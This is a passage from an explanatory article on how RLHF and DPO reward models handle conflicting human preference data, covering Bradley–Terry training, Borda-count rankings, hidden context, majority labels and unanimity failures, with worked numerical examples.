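# Aligning a language model to conflicting preferences: reward models and joint optimisation

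## How comparisons train a model, and where they conflict

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. It can then produce both good and bad answers to a request, so developers train it further to favour the ones people want. They mostly do this with comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. These choices often conflict. Two people may pick different answers from the same pair, a rater told to reward helpfulness may disagree with one told to avoid harm, and a person who sees the same pair again three days later may choose the other answer.

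The standard way to learn from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to an answer to a given prompt. Then they train the language model to write answers that score highly. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x.

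### One comparison, step by step

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. The other suggests saying you were busy and letting the professor deal with it. A rater prefers the polite answer. The dataset stores the prompt x, the winner y_w and the loser y_l, and often nothing else.

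To turn such records into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of the logistic loss:

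−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the polite answer leads by 3, the loss is 0.05 and training changes the scores little. If it trails by 3, the loss is 3.05, and training pushes its score up and the curt answer's score down. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for the professor's email would leave the loss unchanged, so this training doesn't put answers to different prompts on a common scale.

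In the second step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally a copy of the language model from before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers the policy writes, and equals zero when the two distributions are the same. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from, where the scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

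This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Divide the objective by β and flip its sign. The task is now to minimise the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it becomes a factor exp(r/β) on π_ref. The products π_ref · exp(r/β) do not sum to one, so divide them by their sum over all answers, Z(x). What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between the policy and this rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x), and the policy has no influence on Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

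π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose 74 of 100 raters choose the polite answer and 26 the curt one, and the reference model writes both equally often. The logistic loss is smallest when σ of the score gap equals 0.74, so the gap is about 1.05. With β = 1, the best policy writes the polite answer 2.8 times as often as the curt one, which matches the raters' ratio. With β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, it writes the polite answer about 35,000 times as often.

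Z(x) runs over every possible answer, so in practice nobody can compute it. RLHF works towards the best policy by sampling answers and adjusting. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids the sampling with some algebra. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, the two Z(x) terms cancel. The logistic loss becomes

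−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Every term is now a probability that the language model assigns. Training on this loss raises the polite answer's probability relative to the curt one's, with the largest adjustments where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and therefore that assumption's effects on conflicting comparisons.

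### Four origins of conflict

Suppose a second rater reads the two replies to the professor and picks the curt one. The new record is the same as the old one, but with the winner and loser swapped. A *preference source* is anything that a set of comparisons comes from and that may disagree with another source: a person, a group, a rating criterion or a dataset. Conflicting records can come from differences between people, criteria or datasets, or from random error alone.

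Comparisons can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake, because people may want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority a little but deprives poorer students of advice they rely on.

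The same person can also rank two answers differently when the criterion changes. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of two answers to the question of how to become a serial killer. The more complete and better organised answer wins on helpfulness but loses on harmlessness. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected the two kinds of judgement separately. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer, while others tried to provoke it and marked the more harmful answer. A reward model that learned mainly one criterion did much worse than chance on the other, so the criteria conflict on much of this data. Yet a model trained on the mixture learned both, and larger models did this better. Presumably the prompts helped, because a model can tell from a request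 for a bank robbery plan which criterion applies. It can't tell this from the prompt in a pair like the one in *Safe RLHF*, where both rankings are attached to the same prompt.

Datasets also conflict because of how they are built. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM and Community Alignment both set out to recruit a diverse range of people, but they differ in where the answers come from and how preferences are recorded. PRISM starts each conversation with answers from a pool of 21 models and records how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. Community Alignment takes every answer from one model, sampled for variety of stance, and does not rank the rejected answers. Labels can also come from different kinds of judges. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked the labels of two widely used datasets against a specialised reward model. Both UltraFeedback,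 which uses ratings from GPT-4, and HelpSteer, which averages human scores, often favoured the answer that the reward model scored lower. This does not make the labels wrong, since the reward model has its own standard, but a developer who combines such datasets is mixing labels based on different standards.

The mathematics assumes that conflicts come from random error, and such error is common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, or 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between two people would also appear if one person judged the same pair twice.

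Even this inconsistency is not purely random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed 404 participants over at least three sessions and found that answers were less stable on scenarios they considered difficult, and among people who weighed more features. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that workload, breaks and what a rater has just read could also affect choices, but the usual datasets don't record these factors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people answer some questions without having a view, and on others form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Such answers would do little harm if they were evenly scattered, but when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point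 scale.

### Why standard training reads all of it as noise

The reason is that the Bradley–Terry formula, as Zeng and colleagues derive it, assumes a single chooser. The chooser perceives each answer's worth as its true score plus a random disturbance, r(x, y) + ε, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the probability of each choice is exactly σ of the score difference. The derivation has one r, which all raters share, and one ε. If a rater picks the lower-scoring answer, only ε can account for it, whether the rater was tired, poor, looking for harm or working on another dataset.

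Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information *hidden context*: anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. They write the worth of an answer a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. For the Pell Grant, z would be the student's income. The reward model never sees z, so the training data reflect only an average over it:

P(a beats b) = the share of cases z in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), counting ties as half

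The variable z can represent all four origins, including random error, which amounts to a fresh draw of z each time. Suppose 80% of students are well off and always prefer other content, while the remaining 20% always want the grant. Or suppose every student wavers and prefers other content 80% of the time. Both populations produce an 80–20 split, so the logistic loss has the same minimum. More data would help in the second case, because independent errors average out, but in the first it would only give a more precise estimate of how many well-off students use the service. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores then rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another candidate.

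Developers often discard information before this point. Bai and colleagues let raters express how strong each preference was, then dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. When several raters vote on a pair, many projects keep only the majority's choice, so a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote are recorded identically. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to the view that raters are interchangeable observers of one truth.

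Training on every rater's label, rather than only the majority verdict, does not fully solve the problem. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley–Terry reward models both ways. Both kinds of model favoured one answer about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

### How much people disagree, and over what

Measuring disagreement requires several raters per pair, which most datasets lack. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, assembled three human-labelled datasets with multiple raters per pair and computed the average share of raters who sided with the majority. For Reddit TL;DR, they could use only the small part of the data with more than one label per pair.

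| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters per pair (average) | Share siding with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Which of two chat answers is better overall | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | How helpful each of two chat answers is | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Which of two summaries is better | 7.56 | 84% |

Small groups produce majorities by luck, so these shares can overstate agreement. Four raters who choose by coin toss will side with their majority 69% of the time on average, and three will do so 75% of the time. HelpSteer2's 74% is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. MultiPref's 63% is below the coin-toss figure, probably because raters who declared a tie still count in the total. Only the 84% for summaries shows strong agreement by itself, since seven or eight raters tossing coins would reach about 65%.

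Cohen's kappa measures how much raters agree, with zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement. Using a version that penalises large differences more, Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. So raters of chat answers share a standard, though a weak one. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters chose different winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

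To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example of what divided raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
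| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous task | How to "pretend" to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | Whether to discuss physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
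| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal or another | Two ways to reject a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A wrong algorithm in a mathematics answer | 14% | 24% |

Length and layout are the most common causes of disagreement, well ahead of moral or political disputes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual leanings, with outright errors in the answers playing a part in only 14% and 24% of cases. However, the labellers agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6), and finding a plausible cause for a split does not show that the same raters would split the same way a week later. The retest figures suggest that many would not, at least where the preference is slight. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. Disputes over refusals are common in MultiPref and nearly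 absent from HelpSteer2, which may be because MultiPref draws partly on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data.

### What a developer can do with the conflict

Some disagreement between raters should be addressed by asking better questions before training. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. If so, a clearer instruction would remove the disagreement, which no algorithm should be used to represent. For the disagreement that remains, a developer has four broad options, and the choice depends heavily on what information the dataset includes.

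Merging raters' conflicting preferences into one score is the default because it requires only the compared pairs. However, it resolves every disagreement without showing how. A developer who wants to preserve the disagreement can fit a distribution of scores to each answer, or fit several reward functions. Halpern and colleagues took the second approach in 2025, aiming for "pairwise calibration", in which the share of reward functions that favour an answer matches the share of raters who favoured it. Neither approach requires data on which rater made which choice.

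If the dataset identifies its raters, the developer can split the data by person or group and train a reward model for each. Each model then has less data to learn from, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a separate model for each user can create echo chambers. The remaining option suits conflicts between criteria or datasets, where the labels are already sorted by source. The developer keeps the signals separate and trains a single policy on all of them together. That policy still has to answer the serial killer question one way or the other, so the developer must decide how much each signal counts.

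## What one reward model learns from conflicting comparisons

A developer who merges all comparisons into one score also adopts a rule for settling disagreements, usually without choosing it. If there is plenty of data and training can set each answer's score freely, the reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

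Take one prompt and a pool of candidate answers, and let each comparison pair two answers from the pool at random. The Borda count of an answer y is its average chance of beating another answer z from that pool:

Borda(y) = E_z[P(y beats z)]

Now take a single pair and write d for the score gap r(y) − r(z). If a share P of raters pick y, the average logistic loss on this pair is

−P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log σ(−d)

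The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of log σ(−d) is −σ(d). The derivative of the loss is therefore −P(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − P)σ(d), which simplifies to σ(d) − P, the predicted win rate minus the real one. Training raises y's score relative to z's when the model predicts too few wins for y, and lowers it when the model predicts too many.

If y met only one opponent, training would stop once the prediction matched the raters' choices. But r(y) is a single number and y meets many opponents, so it usually can't match every win rate at once. Training settles where the errors cancel, which means that σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z) averages to zero over the opponents. Rearranged, this gives

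Borda(y) = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))]

The right side increases with r(y) because σ is an increasing function. Every answer is compared with the same pool, so the same increasing function converts each answer's score into its Borda count. Ranking answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. If one shared reward function generated the choices, the Borda order would be the true order. When raters conflict, the Borda order can be surprising, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. In that example, every rater picks the answer they value more, and developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair.

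| Answer | What it is worth to raters | Average worth | Win rates | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% against b, 60% against c | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| b | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 40% against a, 90% against c | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| c | 2 to everyone | 2 | 40% against a, 10% against b | 0.33 | 0 |

Answer a has the highest average worth and wins a majority against each rival. The reward model still ranks b first because b beats c so heavily. It predicts that b wins 54% of its comparisons with a, when a actually wins 60% of them. More data would not correct this, because the scores were already fitted as if the data were unlimited.

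*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also orders answers by Borda count when it has enough data. The higher an answer's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the reference model.

### Why strong preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters always pick the answer they value more, an answer's Borda count is the share of the pool that it beats for each rater, averaged over raters. A rater who strongly prefers an answer to all the others and a rater who only slightly prefers it both contribute 1, so the strength of their preferences doesn't affect the count.

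Real raters are less consistent when two answers are close, so the strength of a preference affects how often they choose one side, but this effect levels off as preferences get stronger. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of 5 units produces the same choice 99.3% of the time, and a preference of 50 units raises that by less than one percentage point.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summary length. They divide raters into three user types of equal size, and the raters within each type share one reward function.

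| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average. Two of the three types prefer medium to short by 1 unit, so they pick it σ(1) = 73.1% of the time. The type that likes short summaries prefers short by 3 units, so it picks medium only σ(−3) = 4.7% of the time. Overall, medium wins (73.1 + 4.7 + 73.1) / 3 = 50.3% of its comparisons with short. It wins the same share against long, and short and long split their comparisons evenly, so medium has the highest Borda count and ranks first.

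The 3-unit preference pulls medium's win rate about 45 points below an even split within that type. The two 1-unit preferences each raise it by 23 points, so together they narrowly outweigh the 3-unit preference, even though they add up to only 2 units.

The fitted score gap is only about 0.013. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three lengths equally often, the best policy writes medium summaries only 1.14 times as often as short ones. If the developer instead trained on the average row of the table, the policy would write short summaries 28 times as often as medium ones. The reward model therefore gets the order only slightly wrong, but it fails to capture the three types' strong average preference for short summaries. If raters always chose the summary they preferred, medium would win 67% of its comparisons and the policy would favour it much more.

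A simulation by Shirali and colleagues produced the same pattern in a trained policy. They placed 40 possible answers on a circle and created three preference types, with favourites at −10, 0 and 10. Average reward was highest near −10 and 10, but the policy that DPO learned favoured answers near 0.

### When the Borda count is a reasonable rule

In many situations the Borda order and the order by average utility are the same. An answer's utility to a rater can be split into its average over all raters and that rater's deviation from the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders agree if the deviations are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer.

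The proof compares two answers, a and b, against the same alternatives, where a has the higher average. Their deviations from those averages have the same shape, so raters choose a over any third answer at least as often as they choose b over it. Raters also choose a over b more than half the time, so a has the higher Borda count. The argument works for normal, uniform and many other distributions, so it does not require the Gumbel distribution behind the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary rater error, which accounts for much of the conflict in real data, does little harm to the ranking as long as it affects all answers alike.

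A reward model can fail to rank answers by their average worth when some answers divide people more than others do. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case in which the answers were numbers from 0 to 1. Any number a below 0.8 is worth a to everybody. From 0.8 upwards, a is worth 2a to half the raters and nothing to the other half, so its average worth is still a. The Borda count is about 0.9 just below the threshold and 0.45 at the threshold. The scores they fitted to simulated comparisons closely followed this drop, even though average worth keeps rising.

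Differing preferences about length, the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found, probably also break the independence condition, because someone who likes one long answer will tend to like others. If so, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right, though it may still be.

The Pell Grant example shows how poorer students can lose. Suppose again that 80% of the college chatbot's users are well off, and that grant advice makes responses 1 unit less useful to each of them but 20 units more useful to each poorer student. The advice raises average usefulness by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units. It still wins only 20% of comparisons, and that share would be the same if each poorer student gained 2,000 units.

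Even when raters sometimes choose the answer they value less, a majority's slight preference can outweigh a minority's strong objection. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer one answer, valuing it at 1 unit and the other at 0.5, while the remaining 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. The offensive answer wins 56% of comparisons and ranks first, although its average value is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the other answer.

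However, maximising average utility can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A rule that limits everyone's influence guards against this. The Borda count also tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as a compromise to which no group strongly objects, but note the classic complaint that such a rule rewards blandness.

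Whether that is a fault depends on the developer's aim. In the summary example, a medium summary gives every type 1 unit, whereas a short one leaves two of the three types with nothing. A developer who cares most about the worst-off type would choose medium too. Shirali and colleagues prefer the average partly for a technical reason. Adding a constant to all of one type's utilities changes neither that type's choices nor the ranking by average utility, but it can change which type appears worst off. Comparisons therefore don't provide enough information to apply a worst-off rule, though anonymous comparisons can't in general be used to recover the average either.

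It is hard to say how often the two orders differ in practice. Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data using three invented types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on the anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average utility. Some of the mismatches must be ordinary training error, and real preferences are not so neatly opposed.

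### How the pool of candidates changes the ranking

The Borda count averages over opponents, so it depends on which opponents are in the pool and how often each appears. An answer can move up or down without anybody changing their mind about it. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types and three answers:

| Answer | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
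| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

y₂ beats y₁ in 50.2% of direct comparisons, but it beats y₃ in only 52.0%, while y₁ beats y₃ in 57.5%. If y₁ and y₂ make up equal shares of the pool, y₂ ranks first until y₃'s share reaches about 3.7%, after which y₁ ranks first. This switch would occur even with unlimited data.

The ranking also depends on how decisive raters are. When the pool contains equal numbers of all three answers, y₁ ranks first. If raters become less decisive, so that every utility difference has half its former effect on their choices, y₂ ranks first instead, even though the utilities themselves have not changed.

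Shirali and colleagues tested whether this happens with real opinions, using 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They treated Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party as three user types. They estimated each option's value to a group from the share of that group that picked it, then used these values to calculate Borda counts.

In one question, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With all options sampled equally, "not too likely" ranked first by Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A modest change in the sampling produced a different Borda winner.

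Changing how often options are sampled could alter the Borda ranking on 306 of 1,519 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. For each of the 306, Shirali and colleagues calculated the smallest change needed to alter the ranking, measured by total variation distance, the share of the sampling that has to move from some options to others. For half of them, a distance of less than 0.23 was enough.

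A distance of 0.23 is not small on a question with four options, where a shift of that size could almost remove one option from the pool. But language models don't necessarily sample their answers evenly, so real pools may be further from uniform. The test also treats each political group as one type and any disagreement within the group as wavering, which could skew the result in either direction. On most questions, the Borda ranking matched the ranking by average utility. Shirali and colleagues suggest this was because the groups often answered alike.

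Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment contain different pools of answers, so the same people could judge both by the same standards and still produce different rankings.

Near-duplicate answers, which voting theorists call clones, are a special case. Language models produce many of them because they repeat a few answers with small changes in wording. Suppose a pool of 100 answers to one prompt contains 49 versions of y₁, 49 of y₂ and two of y₃. In this pool y₂ ranks first, but adding two more paraphrases of y₃ moves y₁ above y₂.

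In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) argue that when a near-copy of an answer joins the pool, a reward model should give the copy and the original almost the same score and barely change the other scores. They prove that standard training lacks this property, even with the usual penalty on large scores, and propose weighting the comparisons to achieve it.

The weights come from a map of possible answers in which similar answers lie close together. A candidate's weight is the chance that a random point on the map is closer to it than to any other candidate. A candidate with no close neighbours therefore gets a large weight, while two paraphrases split the weight of one region. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two candidates' weights. As long as similar answers get similar win rates, adding a clone changes the scores very little.

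The weighted ranking still depends on the pool. The weighting replaces the number of times an answer appears with the amount of space around it. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two answers count as close. This can be awkward in language, because two answers about a medicine may differ only in the word "not", and a measure based on wording could treat them as clones.

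### Majority labels and strategic raters

Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict before training, which changes the voting rule. Every win rate above 50% becomes 100%, and every rate below 50% becomes 0%. An answer's average win rate is then the share of its contests it wins by majority. Ranking answers by this share is the Copeland rule, another established voting method.

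Majority labels help in the example with answers worth 6, 2.8 and 2 on average, because answer a wins both of its comparisons and moves from second place to first. They don't help the poorer students, whose 20% becomes 0%. In the summary example, majority labels raise medium's 50.3% to 100%, and the scores would then grow without limit unless training penalised large ones.

This assumes that the majority verdict reflects all raters, but a typical dataset has only a few votes per pair. If 60% of people prefer an answer, a random panel of three will favour it 65% of the time, and a panel of five 68% of the time. The training data therefore fall between the two rules, and the number of raters per pair can change which answer wins. For the same three answers, panels of three would leave b in first place, while panels of five would put a there.

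Another weakness of the Borda count is that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this point from the voting literature without working through an example. In a simple example, 55 of 100 raters prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, 45 prefer the brief one, and all 100 rank a wrong answer last. The detailed answer wins 55% of its comparisons with the brief one and 100% with the wrong one, an average of 77.5%. The brief answer averages 72.5%, so the detailed one ranks first.

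Suppose 11 of the raters who like brevity start choosing the wrong answer whenever it appears beside the detailed one. The detailed answer's average falls to 72%, and the brief answer takes first place. If all 45 raters who like brevity did this, the wrong answer's average would rise from 0% to 22.5%, so the policy would write it more often. If each comparison were labelled by the majority of all 100 raters, this tactic would fail here, because the detailed answer would still win a majority against both of the others.

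To use this tactic, raters need some idea of how others will vote and a reason to care about the result. Paid crowdworkers may have neither. The risk seems greater when a company trains a public chatbot on users' feedback, especially if an organised group wants to change its answers on a particular topic.

### When the reward model cannot give every answer its own score

Everything so far assumes that training can set each answer's score freely. A real reward model calculates all scores with one set of parameters. This lets it score answers that nobody has compared, but it also means that changing one score changes others.

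The restriction can break unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, which is a basic requirement on voting rules. Unanimity means that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. The Borda count meets this requirement when raters are consistent. If everyone prefers y to z, anyone who prefers z to some third answer also prefers y to that answer, so y wins more often. But in 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that unanimity can fail when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of the answer. Halpern and colleagues note that the result covers a wide family of loss functions, including the logistic loss.

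Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one rater. Each answer has two features, and training may choose any two weights whose squares add up to 1. With numbers filled in, the example looks like this:

| Answer | Features | Worth to the rater | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | about 1 |
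| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

The rater always chooses c over b, but the reward model scores b higher. Answer a differs from both other answers by about 1 on the first feature, so a large weight on that feature lowers the loss on two of the three comparisons. Answers b and c are almost identical, so ranking them wrongly hardly increases the loss. Training therefore puts nearly all the available weight on the first feature, which gives c a negative score.

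When several raters disagree, their disagreement limits the reward model's weights, whereas with one rater the limit has to come from outside the comparisons. A large score gap between two answers incurs a heavy loss whenever a rater prefers the lower-scored one, so training keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a finite budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are frequent or that involve very different answers.

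They also argue that unanimity matters most when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than a crowd of people, who will rarely all agree. Violating unanimity would then mean giving a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, if the networks' parameters have a suitable limit. In the proof for polynomials, one camp has two thirds of the votes and the other has one third, and they disagree about every pair except one. The two answers in that pair are extremely close together, and the scores that best fit the disputed pairs rank them the wrong way round.

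These are worst cases, and the constructions need more answers as the model becomes more flexible. For a polynomial of degree d, they need d(d + 1) + 2 answers, or 112 when d is 10. The theorems do not show how often a large reward model fails on ordinary data. Because the two misranked answers are so similar, the error may be harmless, unless answers that people would consider very different have similar features. Hollender and Kraiczy expect the failures to extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the design behind current language models, but have not proved it.

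Changing the data works better, at least in theory. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions. The guarantee extends to pairs that nobody has compared. Roughly, if the fitted weights went against a direction that all voters favour, training could reduce every voter's loss by rotating the weights towards that direction. If the lengths vary, spreading the directions evenly does not guarantee unanimity.

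Even under these ideal conditions, training may fail to find weights that agree with the majority on every comparison when such weights exist. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a defect. If the voters form two camps, following the majority means adopting one camp's view entirely at 51% support and dropping it entirely at 49%. A developer may prefer a reward that shifts gradually between the two views as support changes.

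A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. Achieving even coverage is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. The proof also requires the features to stay fixed, but developers often train them together with the rest of the reward model, so a dataset that was balanced at the start may not stay balanced.

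## What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Standard training ranks answers by Borda count. In general, no algorithm can recover the average utility of the answers from the same comparisons unless the developer also knows something about who made them or how strongly those people felt.

### Two populations with the same choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two answers and two populations. Suppose a brief answer is worth 0 to everyone, and raters always pick the answer they value more. The populations differ only in how they value a detailed answer:

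| Population | Worth to one half | Worth to the other half | Average worth | Share who pick it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

The detailed answer is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, yet both populations produce the same data. An algorithm that always gives the same output for the same data must therefore rank the answers wrongly for at least one population, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

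Real raters are inconsistent, and how often they choose each answer partly reveals how strongly they prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the detailed answer would win 61% of comparisons in the first population and 39% in the second, so we could distinguish the two from their raters' choices. But this is not always possible. If everyone in one population prefers the brief answer by 0.41 units, the detailed answer wins 40% of the time. In another population, 90% of people might prefer the brief answer by 0.69 units and pick the detailed one a third of the time, while the other 10% prefer the detailed answer by 10 units and nearly always pick it. The detailed answer again wins 40% of the time, but its average lead is now 0.9 × (−0.69) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.38 units instead of −0.41.

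Even when an algorithm ranks two answers correctly, it may badly misjudge the size of the gap between them. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with just two Bradley–Terry raters and two answers, any algorithm's error can be arbitrarily large. If both raters pick an answer two thirds of the time, its average lead is 0.69 units. If one picks it 99.9% of the time and the other 33.4%, the overall share is the same but the average lead is 3.1 units, and it grows without limit as the first rater approaches certainty. These errors matter because the best policy depends on exp(r/β), so a small β greatly magnifies them.

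Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any number of answers and any preference model in which choice probabilities change continuously with utility. Their proof dilutes a population with indifferent people. If everyone prefers one answer by 1 unit, its average lead is 1 unit. The average is the same if 99% of people are indifferent and the other 1% prefer the answer by 100 units, but the answer then wins only 50.5% of comparisons. If only one person in 10,000 has a preference, and it is 10,000 units strong, the answer wins 50.005% of comparisons, and detecting its lead takes about 10,000 times as many comparisons as before. Further dilution brings the data arbitrarily close to coin tosses, whatever the original ranking. No fixed amount of data is therefore enough to beat guessing by a reliable margin in every population with the same average utilities.

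These are worst cases, and the prospects improve when there are few user types and many answers. With two answers and two types, there is only one win rate from which to determine three unknowns: each type's reward gap and the first type's share of people. With five answers, there are ten win rates and nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but Procaccia and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies such mixtures when there are enough answers. A developer would still have to assume how many types there are.

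Even when all the comparisons come from one person, they may not show which policy that person prefers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, a 2025 paper, considers two policies that differ on only two prompts, with each policy better on one. Two people can prefer the same answer on each prompt, and so produce identical comparisons, but want different policies because they disagree about which prompt matters more.

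### Repeated questions and the option not to choose

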